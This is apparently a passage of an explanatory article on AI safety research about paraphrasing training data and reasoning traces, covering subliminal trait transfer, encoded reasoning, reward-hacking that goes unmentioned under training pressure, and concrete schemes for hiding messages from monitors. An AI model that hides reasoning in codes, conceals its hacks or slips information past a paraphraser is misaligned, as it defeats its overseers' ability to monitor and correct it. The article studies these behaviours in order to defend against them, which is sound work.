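The same researchers told Llama to love various animals and had it paraphrase Alpaca answers and solutions to maths problems. Every student model named its target animal more often after training than before. Some of the paraphrases were noticeably more colourful than the originals. In one logo design, the model told to love tigers changed "a warm color like orange" to a "vibrant orange hue", and the filter for tiger-related text removed that example.

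The results between model families were mixed. A Llama student trained on paraphrases by a misaligned Qwen2.5-7B became more misaligned, but a Qwen student trained on Llama's paraphrases did not. The researchers describe these effects as minimal and the tests as preliminary. They suspect that Llama picks up subtle biases more easily than Qwen.

Draganov and colleagues found much stronger transfer between families, but their source models wrote their own answers and could choose tea or blackcurrants as examples. A paraphrasing model has to keep the examples it is given. If the traces that pass between families are mostly in the choice of content, as the *Phantom Transfer* results suggest, a paraphrasing model has few opportunities to leave them. Gisler and colleagues' results can't show whether this is true, because they used GPT-4.1 nano as both the rewriting model and the student in every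 test.

### How wording can carry a preference

Blank and colleagues, who found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a vector added to a model's internal activity, also looked for a matching change in the student. Write h for a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, while it processes a prompt. They computed two average differences over many prompts:

v₁ = average of h(with the instruction) − h(without it)

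v₂ = average of h(student after training) − h(student before training)

The vector v₁ is the effect of the instruction on the model that writes the training data, and v₂ is the effect of training on the student. When a student trained on the cat-loving model's numbers, v₂ came to point in much the same direction as v₁. When a student trained on ordinary numbers, the two vectors stayed nearly at right angles.

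Adding the student's vector, v₂, to an untrained model made it name the target more often. Resetting the trained student's activity along v₂ to its value before training removed more than half of the preference.

The likely reason is that the vector makes the training text easier to predict. Text from a model with a vector added is more probable under a copy of that model with the same vector, so learning the vector helps the student match its training examples. Blank and colleagues measured this for the cat-loving model's numbers. The model predicted them better with the cat instruction in its prompt than without it, and adding v₁ instead of the instruction produced about a third of that improvement. Students also learned vectors that pointed in random directions, although these had no recognisable effect on their answers.

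Most of this evidence comes from number sequences, but the researchers repeated the main tests on paraphrases. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to love tigers, had it paraphrase Alpaca answers, and used a stricter filter than in the informal experiment. The student acquired the preference. Adding the vector without the instruction was enough to pass the preference on, and the effect depended on the vector being present while the model paraphrased.

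This account would explain why insults made so little difference in the dolphin experiment. The vector is present no matter what sentence the model is rewording, and it can influence the choice between two equally faithful wordings. It may also explain why preferences for some animals transferred better than others. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen and found that a preference was more likely to pass to a student if adding its vector strongly changed an untrained model's answers. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the answers, and no student acquired the preference. The same might be true of wolves in GPT-4.1 nano, but researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect that model's internal activity to check.

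The vectors also seem to be specific to one model, even within a family. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a cat-loving version of itself, the rate at which it preferred cats rose from 2% to about 68%. When they trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same numbers, the rates changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

That is useful to a developer who wants to preserve a student's ability. A larger model from the student's family did well as a rewriter in de la Fuente and Conmy's tests, and it might be much less likely to pass on a hidden preference than a copy of the student. This is only a guess, because it combines results from different models and kinds of data.

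A single vector did not fully account for the preference for cats in Qwen, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that it explains everything. It is also less obvious how one fixed vector could carry a skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters until it was right 97.6% of the time, then had it answer ordinary Alpaca prompts. A fresh copy of the same model, trained on those answers, gained 16.8 percentage points at counting letters, while a control student gained nothing. This suggests that the traces of one model's training are not limited to simple preferences, but it doesn't show that a skill can pass through paraphrases, because the Qwen model wrote these answers from scratch.

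### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

If Nief and colleagues are right that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a developer could avoid these problems by training all the student's weights. But they tested number sequences, not paraphrases. The students in the informal Llama experiment were trained with LoRA. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the dolphin students were too, because, as Nief and colleagues point out, the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

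*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* disputes part of the earlier evidence. Transfer had peaked at medium add-on sizes because every size was trained with the same learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, and small add-ons need larger steps. When the later study chose the best learning rate for each size, transfer fell steadily as add-on size increased.

Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference, but it needed far more data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference. The sequences had to be distinct. For students with large add-ons, 40 passes through 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes through 25,800.

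The researchers suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can fit a small dataset by memorising it. Memorising gets harder with each new example, but adopting the preference that shaped all the examples remains one simple change. This explanation fits Gisler and colleagues' suspicion that more varied sentences would have strengthened their effect.

The objection therefore holds for small datasets but not in general. Full fine-tuning would probably have weakened the effect in experiments with 10,000 paraphrases, but a company that rewrites millions of documents can't rely on it to do so.

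It is also unclear whether constraining the student during training helps. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a penalty on large changes to the weights strengthened the transfer from number sequences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* tested a different penalty, which keeps the student's probabilities close to those of the original model and is strongest early in training. This penalty substantially reduced the transfer, and more consistently than paraphrasing the data did. The findings may be compatible, since the penalties restrict different things, but a developer would have to test any particular penalty before relying on it.

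### Writing in another model's style

An informal study from August 2026 tested whether a model still leaves its own traces when it tries to write like another model. The trait studied was identity, meaning which company's model a student model claims to be. Earlier work had found that a student trained on 1,000 answers from Claude may start saying it is Claude.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 1,000 everyday requests while imitating one another. They either named the model to imitate or supplied three anonymous examples of its answers. They then removed explicit references to identity, trained three different student models on the answers and asked each student who it was.

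On average, the students claimed to belong to the actual writer's model family 17.7 percentage points more often than students trained on human-written answers. Imitation raised how often students claimed to be the imitated model by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The imitations captured some of the imitated model's style. The researchers trained a classifier that could tell the three models' normal answers apart 82% of the time. Its average score for the imitated model rose by 13.7 points when another model was imitating it, and by 10.6 points in the students' own later writing. The students had picked up some of that style too, but their claims about identity still followed the model that had produced the text.

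In one exception, a DeepSeek student's claims moved noticeably from Gemini towards Claude when Gemini imitated Claude. The researchers did only one training run for most combinations, but they repeated the strongest imitation twice more and got the same pattern.

If this carries over to rewriting, the rewriting model's traces should tend to dominate for traits like identity, because it produces the final words. But the study tests imitation, in which a model chooses both the content and the wording of its answer, whereas a rewriting model starts from someone else's answer. An earlier experiment with a similar set-up is a little closer to rewriting. When the researchers radically changed the language and formatting of the answers, two of three students almost entirely stopped taking on the original writer's identity. The third, again a DeepSeek model, still took it on substantially, which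 suggests that some of the trace was in the content.

### Changing the source model and the rewriting model separately

Tang and Yen tested rewriting directly, varying both the source model and the rewriting model. The source models were the harm-accepting, harm-avoiding and original versions of Qwen3-32B. Three smaller models paraphrased each source model's answers, using Gisler and colleagues' instruction with an added requirement to leave the final answer unchanged. None of these smaller models had been instructed or trained to have a particular trait.

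The table shows how often a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm to people after training on answers rewritten by two of these models. Before training, its rate was 35%. The figures for rewritten answers are that starting rate plus the changes Tang and Yen report.

| Source of the answers | Not rewritten | Rewritten by Ministral-8B | Rewritten by Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting model | 31% | 8% | 20% |
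| Original model | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Harm-avoiding model | 59% | 25% | 47% |

In every column, the student avoided harm least often when the answers came from the harm-accepting model, so the source model still had an influence. But the choice of rewriting model mattered at least as much. When the student was trained on answers from the original Qwen3-32B, it avoided harm in 21% of cases if Ministral had reworded them and in 54% if Granite had. Training on the harm-avoiding model's answers as reworded by Ministral made the student avoid harm less often than it had before any training.

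Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a 33-point gap. When Tang and Yen repeated some of their other training runs, the significant differences between repeats ranged from four to nine points. The questions also varied slightly between rewriting models, because the researchers kept only questions whose three rewritten answers were all still correct.

The idea that each rewriting model passed on its own attitude to harm doesn't explain all the results. It would fit Ministral, which avoided harm in only 14% of cases when tested itself, but not Granite. Granite's own rate was 24%, lower than the student's 35% before training, yet its rewrites raised the student's rate to 54%. Ministral's effect also depended on the student. Its rewrites of the original model's answers lowered the Qwen student's rate by 14.5 points but raised a Granite student's by 13.1.

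Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that generates the data, since its text can pass inspection and still carry a preference. Testing Granite and Ministral this way would have been a poor guide to how their rewrites affected a student. A developer would learn more by training one small student on a sample of the rewritten text and another on the same text before rewriting, then comparing how the two behave.

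## Reasoning traces rewritten before distillation

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train student models on these reasoning traces as well as on the answers. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student built on Llama-3.2-1B solved 30.1% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training on another model's traces, but only 4.2% after training on the final answers alone. For a student built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 74.9% and 6.1%. According to *TraceForge* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used curated traces to pass reasoning ability to smaller models.

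According to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), companies often show outsiders a brief summary of a closed model's reasoning instead of the detailed trace, to make the model harder to copy.

A trace is usually much longer than the answer it leads to, so it has more room for unwanted material. It might contain encoded reasoning, in which the model stores intermediate results in the wording or layout of ordinary-looking text. For example, a model could write a numbered list when a result is even and a bulleted list when it is odd, then look back at the list several steps later to recall which it was. A person checking the maths would notice nothing. A model that could encode any kind of reasoning this way might plan something harmful in a trace that looked like the solution to a homework problem.

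A trace might also contain unsafe reasoning in plain words, such as a decision to cheat on a test that the model can't pass. A faithful paraphrase would keep that decision, even if it destroyed the code in the list styles.

### Paraphrased maths from Claude

In 2025, Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on encoded reasoning to solve maths problems. Roger had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 of that version's reasoning traces, all of which had reached the correct answer. Roger then trained two students from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length. One trained on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases.

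The two students had nearly the same accuracy on 1,500 attempts at MATH, a collection of competition problems. Roger's later estimates imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. If the source model had been storing useful information in its wording, the second student should have done clearly worse.

The rewriting model followed rules that standardised the style, but it sometimes changed the meaning too. In one trace, the source model worked out the sine of 330° correctly, wrote "Actually, hang on" and checked the next step. The paraphrase replaced that remark with "This is wrong", although there was no error. The student trained on paraphrases also wrote "This is wrong" after correct steps. Its accuracy hardly fell, which suggests that the exact wording of these remarks did little to help solve the problems.

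Roger also had the rewriting model paraphrase the traces in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent. Accuracy was slightly lower with these paraphrases, and the real difference is probably larger than the one measured. The results are not exactly comparable with those of the main comparison, because there Roger had dropped the traces whose length changed by more than a quarter, about 10% of them, and he did not do this for the chunked paraphrases. When he repeated the main comparison with weaker base models, accuracy was much lower overall, but originals and paraphrases still gave similar results.

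Another test deleted words at random, which should damage a fragile code. In the one weaker base model Roger tried, deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. Accuracy fell about as much for paraphrases as for originals, but it should have fallen more for the originals if only they had contained a fragile code. Roger calls the test ambiguous because heavily damaged text is hard for a base model to imitate, with or without a code.

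A trace could also help by giving the model more computing steps before it answers. To check this, Roger trained one student to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering and another to answer with an empty trace. Both did badly, so the content of the traces mattered.

### From equal accuracy to little hidden reasoning

The argument from these results has three premises.

1. If the source model had needed a code in its wording, a student trained on traces without the code would have done clearly worse.
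2. Paraphrasing removed a substantial part of any such code.
3. The student trained on paraphrases did about as well as the student trained on originals.

So a code, if there was one, contributed little to the source model's accuracy. Of the premises behind this conclusion, only the students' similar accuracy was measured.

A code might have helped the source model discover good solutions by trial and error, even if students that read finished solutions don't need it. Roger acknowledges this possibility but would be surprised if a code that useful in the first kind of training were unnecessary in the second.

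How much of a code the paraphrasing removed is harder to settle. Suppose the code was worth E points of accuracy, the paraphrase destroyed a fraction f of it, and accuracy fell in proportion. The gap between the two students would then be g = fE, which gives

E = g / f.

Roger would be very surprised if the paraphrase had destroyed less than a fifth of the code. If the fraction destroyed, f, is at least 0.2, then the code's contribution to accuracy, E, is at most five times the gap, or about 7 points. Written reasoning raised the model's accuracy by more than 50 points, so on this estimate most of the gain comes from readable reasoning.

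The estimate is rough, as Roger says. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so if the two errors were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. A true gap of four points would then be barely possible, and the same formula would put the limit at 20 points instead of 7. The comparison is more precise than this because both students answered the same questions. Roger said that a gap of about five points in a future model would worry him a lot.

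It is also possible that a small amount of readable reasoning produces most of the 50-point gain, in which case accuracy would be a poor guide to how much of the reasoning is readable. Roger is unsure how much this matters, because his main concern is a model that can reason without revealing anything about the topic.

One reader objected that a paraphrase might translate a code without destroying it. If the rewriting model always changed numbered lists to bulleted ones and vice versa, a student could learn the new code as easily as the old. Roger agreed that this could happen, but replied that the rewriting model standardised some features and varied others at random, and that either should break the code. If the rewritten traces always use bullets, or use them at random, a student can't tell from the bullets whether a number was even. The reader thought that paraphrasing in chunks was less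 likely to apply one consistent translation, and the chunked paraphrases did give slightly lower accuracy. That could be weak evidence of a code, or only an effect of the less consistent style.

Another reader pointed out that Anthropic made both models, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might preserve the code in its paraphrases if it had learned the same one. Roger agreed that other rewriting models were worth trying, but said he would be very surprised if the older model could recognise and keep a code that the newer one used. He had tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it was hard to get it to paraphrase such long texts.

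The same reader doubted that maths gives a model any reason to hide its reasoning. Roger answered that a code could develop without a motive to hide, because English may be an inefficient way to write calculations. He added that companies train their models heavily on maths and programming. He also needed a subject where written reasoning helps a great deal, since otherwise there is no accuracy to lose. But the traces in his test came from a model with a generous limit on length. Roger did not test a model under pressure to be brief, which would have more use for a compact code.

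A last objection is that reasoning can mislead through its content. A model could give respectable reasons for a conclusion and leave out the real one, and no rewording would fix that. Roger worried about this more than about codes in the wording, although he guessed that current models did little of either.

### Later tests of the method

Roger's result applies to one early-2025 model on one subject. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the same method again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The paper also has the most direct check on whether paraphrasing removes a code. The researchers planted six known codes in summaries of loan applications, trained a model that read them without error, and then had the summaries paraphrased under instructions adapted from Roger's.

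The paraphrase completely removed only one of the six codes. Two were in the meaning of the summaries, so a faithful paraphrase had to keep them. The other four were in formatting or wording, and can be compared with Roger's guess that a paraphrase removes at least a fifth of a code. Counting a drop from perfect reading to the 50% expected from guessing as complete removal, the paraphrase removed none of the code in upper- and lower-case headings, 8% of a code in list styles, about a third of a code in the choice between "employment" and "job", and all of a code in active and passive sentences. Roger's formula would give a limit of about 17 points if the paraphrase had removed only 8% of a code in Claude's traces, and no limit if it had removed none.

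More aggressive instructions weakened all four of these codes, but a judge model found damaged content in 16% of the summaries it checked, compared with 3% under the milder instructions. The researchers conclude that the method is unreliable whether or not accuracy falls. Unchanged accuracy could mean that there was no code or that the code survived, and lower accuracy could mean that the paraphrase destroyed either a code or useful content.

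They concede that they deliberately trained these codes in, and that a code that developed on its own might be messier and easier to break. Maths also leaves less freedom in what to say than a loan summary does. Their result therefore weakens Roger's conclusion but gives no reason to think Claude had a code.

Other rewriting experiments confirm that a drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* had a small model rewrite traces so that people could still follow them but students would learn less from them. The accuracy of a student with 32 billion weights fell from 54.17% to 46.88% on AIME 2024, a maths competition. The rewriting was meant to cause such a drop, so the result doesn't show that the original traces contained a code. *TraceForge* mentions a milder case, in which students trained on synthetic traces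 did worse at programming, apparently because the style and format didn't suit them. Roger found almost no drop, which avoids this problem and is therefore more informative than a drop would have been.

Encoded reasoning also seems hard for models to learn, at least when the text has to look normal. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to hide numbers in the formatting of its answers. When the prompt supplied the numbers, the model learned to do this almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. When it had to use the hidden text to keep track of its own calculation, it got only 69% of the values right after 760 steps, where guessing would get 50%.

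The exception was a packing problem in which the model lists several ways to fill a bag. Because the choice of packings is arbitrary, it can easily hold a code, and the same model learned to calculate perfectly in that code within about twenty steps. GPT-5.5 could do so from instructions and examples alone. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody had yet observed such reasoning in a model in public use. Still, the packing problem suggests that the risk depends heavily on how much arbitrary choice a task allows.

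### Correct maths from a misaligned model

A trace can affect a student even if it contains no code or unsafe statements. Cloud and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and had it write reasoning for maths problems. They kept only the traces that reached the correct answer and contained no sign of misalignment, then used them to train a fresh copy of the original model. This student became misaligned in conversation, while students trained on traces from aligned source models did not.

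The control students show that maths training by itself was not the cause. The student shared its starting weights with the source model, as in the owl experiment, so the effect may have come from a pattern specific to that model. If so, rewriting the reasoning traces with a model from another family might well have disrupted that pattern. The filter could also have missed slight differences in tone or method that would affect any student and survive a paraphrase. Cloud and colleagues did not rewrite the traces, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

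In Tang and Yen's experiments, science answers still affected student models' attitudes to harm after another model had reworded the answers, so paraphrasing maths traces might not be enough to prevent similar effects. A developer who paraphrased the traces would also have to test for anything the rewriting model added.

Another option is to leave the traces unchanged and alter the training. In *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) limited how far the student's weights could move from their starting values and excluded tokens that were already easy to predict from training. Three small models improved at reasoning about as much as with other methods and kept their ability to refuse harmful requests. This addresses the loss of safety that can follow ordinary distillation, but it is less clear that it would stop the student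 from picking up a trait from a misaligned source model, since even a small weight change in the wrong direction might be enough.

A developer could also have the trusted model write new reasoning that leads to the known answer. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), student models scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, when the model that wrote their training traces could see the correct answer than when it had to work the answer out. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early and then justified it. A filter for correct answers can't catch these traces, because they all end with the correct answer.

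An instruction to derive the answer before stating it recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Training on traces written without access to the answer avoided the loss, with a score of 95.1 afterward compared with 95.2 before. These experiments did not measure alignment or involve rewriting existing traces. A faithful paraphrase should be fairly safe because it keeps the original derivation. A rewrite that replaces bad steps is closer to the harmful case, because the rewriting model already has the answer that the reasoning must reach.

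### Tidying away the evidence

Suppose a customer asks the garage company whether to replace some brake pads. The source model writes in its trace that the pads would last another year but that replacing them now would bring in more money, then answers that they need replacing. A rewriting model instructed to remove dishonest reasoning might delete the remark about money, add a sentence about the dangers of worn brakes and leave the answer unchanged.

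The corrected trace looks better, but the customer still pays for pads that weren't needed. A student trained on many such examples would learn to give the same dishonest advice with an innocent explanation. Anyone monitoring the student by reading its traces would lose the clearest sign that something was wrong.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that produced a similar result in a different way. The run was small, was not part of any production model, and put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

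These figures give a rough estimate of how many hacks went unmentioned. If there were 100 hacks at the start, and hacks increased by the same 26% as the features associated with them, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have missed about four times as many hacks as before, even though it caught nearly as many.

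In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the pressure caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs.

Google's model adapted to a training penalty, with no rewriting involved, and it still mentioned most of its hacks at the end of training. A rewriting model leaves the source model unchanged, but it could make the student's training data more one-sided than Google's model ever became. If it deleted every mention of a hack and left the solutions alone, the data would still contain the hacks but never mention them.

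A developer can avoid this by having the rewriting model change the answer along with the reasoning, so that the customer learns that the pads will last another year. This is harder in programming, where nobody may have found an honest solution to replace the hacked one. It would then be safer to discard the example or train the student on an admission that the task couldn't be done. The developer can find such cases by searching the original traces, which often contain explicit descriptions of the hack, but needs to do this before rewriting them and keep a copy of the originals.

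## Hidden messages in rewritten summaries

A model that writes a summary chooses which facts to include, how to describe them and which to put first. If a second model makes a decision from the summary alone, the first can use those choices to pass on something it was told not to mention.

Suppose the garage company has one model summarise each customer's file and a second model use the summary to decide who gets a free courtesy car. The company doesn't want past complaints to affect the decision, so it tells the first model to leave them out. If the two models share a code, the summary can still reveal whether the customer has complained, without a human reader noticing. The company could try to break the code by having a rewriting model paraphrase every summary before the second model sees it.

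### Paraphrasing by a weaker model

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, proposed this defence and estimated how much hidden information could get past it. (Roger later ran the test on Claude's reasoning traces.) Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a language model can learn to use a code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. To find out the user's politics, the model had to use a birth year and an age to work out which US presidential election the user was describing.

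The model matched the user's views 54% of the time when it answered straight away, and 80% of the time after the researchers trained it to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each of which stood for one election. Opening sentences chosen at random brought no improvement, so the model must have used the information encoded in the sentence when it answered. In two of the six training runs, it never learned to use the code accurately.

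A rewriting model that can read a hidden code might preserve it, so Roger and Greenblatt wanted one too weak to read it. In most of their tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased answers by the stronger GPT-4. Rewording an answer is often easier than writing it, so they hoped the weaker model could do this without making the answers much worse.

They built several coding schemes by hand, hid a random string of bits in each answer, had the answer paraphrased and tried to recover the string. Suppose the string has n bits and comes back complete in a fraction f of answers. If every other answer scrambles it entirely, the average amount of information that gets through per answer is

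C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For long strings this is roughly fn. For example, a 30-bit string that survives in one of every twenty answers gives about 1.2 bits per answer.

Before paraphrasing, some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterwards, almost all carried fewer than two, and only those that had damaged the answers most carried more than one. Roger and Greenblatt put the limit at about three bits per kilobyte of text, which is enough to distinguish eight possibilities in about 170 words. They concluded that this would make encoded reasoning "mostly useless". The limit is less of an obstacle to a sender who needs to succeed only once. In the 30-bit example, one message in twenty arrives whole, and it could contain a short password.

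How much paraphrasing lowered quality depended on the task. On 254 maths questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers. They also did better than new reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote to reach GPT-4's final answer. However, the judge rated only how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was correct. On 256 general requests, paraphrasing lowered the answers' performance by 8%.

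### What got past the weaker model

One scheme hid its message in invented names. In a story about a girl and a bird, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote almost every sentence but kept the town's meaningless name, as a faithful paraphrase should. A rewriting model can't easily tell whether a strange name matters to the story.

Roger and Greenblatt give a simple estimate of how much such schemes can carry. Suppose the receiver spots an n-bit message in a fraction q of answers, and the rewriting model independently spots and removes it in the same fraction. The message gets through when the receiver spots it and the rewriting model doesn't, so the average is about

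nq(1 − q).

With 30 bits and q = 0.9, this comes to 2.7 bits per answer, even though the rewriting model catches nine messages out of ten. The researchers therefore added a judge that penalised answers containing suspicious strings. A version of the scheme that checked its own answers for suspicious strings still got about two bits through without a penalty.

They also expected trouble with examples and with difficult text. A weak model may detect that the choice of an example could be a signal but fail to produce another good one. It may also be unable to determine whether two steps in a computer program can be swapped safely. As a partial remedy, they suggested penalising a source model for unusual choices, such as an obscure example where a standard one would do.

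Their estimate was for 2023 models and schemes that people had designed. A small later test in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) applied the same formula to a code that gave each sentence a particular association. The text carried about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and about 14 afterwards. This shows that three bits per kilobyte is not a general limit, but it didn't test a weaker paraphraser, because one family of models did the encoding, paraphrasing and decoding.

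Messages that depend on exact words are more fragile. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid 104 messages of one to four bits in choices between synonyms. When a small Google model reworded every text, only one message came through complete. When it reworded only the texts flagged by a detector set to avoid false alarms, 103 came through. A more sensitive detector let 32 through but also flagged 35 of the 104 harmless texts. Rewording everything also worked better than filtering in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments. Dimgba and Williams point out that failing to recover a whole message doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

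### Measuring a message by its use

Counting the bits that survive is possible only when researchers know what the message was. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* proposes measuring a hidden message by how much it helps the model that can read it. The usable information in a text is the improvement that the text brings to a reader's score on a chosen task. If U(task) is the best score that readers of a certain kind can achieve without the text, and U(task, text) is the best they can achieve with it, then

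I = U(task, text) − U(task).

The steganographic gap compares two kinds of reader. The receiver knows the code, and the comparison reader has similar abilities but doesn't know it. The gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(comparison reader).

Dividing Δ by I(receiver) gives the share of the receiver's benefit that the comparison reader can't get.

In the garage example, the task could be to guess whether a customer has complained. Suppose half of the customers have, so both readers are right 50% of the time without a summary. With one, the receiver is right 80% of the time and the comparison reader 60%, because a long list of repairs is a clue that anyone can use. The receiver gains 30 points and the comparison reader 10, so the gap is 20 points, or 0.67 of the receiver's gain. The table adds three possible effects of rewriting. All the numbers are invented.

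| Summary | Receiver | Comparison reader | Gap | Share of receiver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.67 |
| Rewriting removes most of the code | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 0.17 |
| Rewriting puts the code into plain words | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0 |
| Rewriting removes everything useful | 50% | 50% | 0 points | undefined |

A small gap can therefore mean three things, and the company has to look at both readers' scores to tell which has happened. If the rewrite put the code into plain words, the second model can still penalise customers who complain, but a person checking the summary can see why.

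Rewriting can increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. For example, researchers trained a small Qwen model to rewrite another model's reasoning about coin flips, which used code words for heads and tails. They rewarded the rewriting model for closing the gap and penalised it when the receiver lost accuracy. It learned to replace the code words with "heads" and "tails", which nearly eliminated the gap. A second rewriting model, trained only to preserve the receiver's accuracy, left the code words in place.

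### Loan summaries after two kinds of paraphrase

The same researchers ran the test with six planted codes, which casts doubt on Roger's result for Claude. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to summarise loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, while indicating it in code. The model also learned to accept or reject applicants from the summary alone. The decision counted as correct depended only on nationality. An applicant's finances predicted the correct decision about 70% of the time, so any higher accuracy had to come from the code.

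For each code, the original version of Qwen then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries under two sets of instructions. In the milder set, adapted from Roger's, it was told to use a standard style and lose no detail. In the stronger set, it was warned of hidden messages and told to choose its own words, sentence structure and layout. The table gives the range of accuracy for the two codes of each type, where guessing would give 50%.

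| Where the code was | Before | Milder paraphrase | Stronger paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The milder instructions called for plain text and one consistent list style, but the formatting codes survived almost intact. They may have survived because the same instructions also required the model to keep the exact structure of the original.

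The stronger paraphrase disrupted the codes in formatting and wording much more, but these figures may overstate how much it removed. The model that read the summaries had learned each code from the originals and could not adjust to the paraphrases. For one code in wording, it was right only 38% of the time, well below chance. Reversing its decisions would have made it right about 62% of the time, so the paraphrase had partly inverted the code instead of erasing it. A student model trained on the paraphrased summaries could learn the inverted code.

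The comparison reader, a model trained on ordinary summaries, decided correctly about 68% of the time on summaries of that kind. The gap also changed little for the codes in meaning after the stronger paraphrase, falling from 48 to 42 points for one and rising from 28 to 30 for the other. For the two codes in wording, it fell to −32 and −21 points. The receiver had learned to rely on the code, so when the code stopped working, the receiver did worse than a reader that looked at the applicant's finances.

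### What the stronger paraphrase cost

The judge model found damage in 16% of the stronger paraphrases. To test whether this damage mattered, the researchers paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to the comparison reader.

| Summaries without a code | All applicants | Should be accepted | Should be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% correct | 71% correct | 67% correct |
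| Milder paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Stronger paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The stronger paraphrase caused an overall loss of only three points, but it made the reader more lenient. The reader wrongly accepted 41% of the applicants it should have rejected, up from 33%. The standard errors are one to two points, so this increase is unlikely to be due to chance, though the three-point rise in the acceptance rate for applicants who should be accepted could be.

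The researchers looked through damaged summaries for an explanation. Some paraphrases had dropped exact figures or replaced them with vaguer ones, such as "more than $11,000" for "$11,457". Paraphrasing had also turned 12 years into "a decade and a half" and "full-time" into "permanent". High expenses and shortfalls are the main reasons to reject an applicant, so vaguer language about them would favour acceptance. This explanation is plausible, but one paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, which makes the applicant look far worse. The researchers did not test whether restoring the lost figures would remove the bias.

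They attribute the damage to how heavily the stronger paraphrase rewrote the text. Between 68% and 84% of its two-word sequences were new, compared with 27% to 54% for the milder one. The set with the most new sequences also had the most damaged summaries, at 24%, but another set with almost as many new sequences had only 14%, so heavy rewriting doesn't always distort the facts to the same degree. A developer could probably reduce the damage by having a program check that every number in the original also appears in the paraphrase, but this would also preserve any message encoded in the numbers.

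### Why a message in the meaning survives

Better instructions for faithful paraphrasing could not have removed messages encoded in a summary's meaning, because a more accurate paraphrase preserves those messages more reliably.

For example, the garage company's first model might mention the colour of a car only when its owner has complained. A paraphrase that keeps every fact will mention the colour for the same customers. Leaving the colour out would remove the hidden message, but the paraphrase would no longer be faithful.

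A rewriting model therefore needs permission to change the content. In one of their prompts, Roger and Greenblatt showed the paraphraser the original question and told it to keep only what was relevant to answering it. This would remove the car's colour but not a signal hidden in the choice between two relevant facts. The company could also fix in advance which facts every summary must contain, so that the first model can't choose between them. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) likewise found that messages carried by a model's general approach to reasoning survived ordinary paraphrase, but a rewrite aimed at that approach removed much of them.

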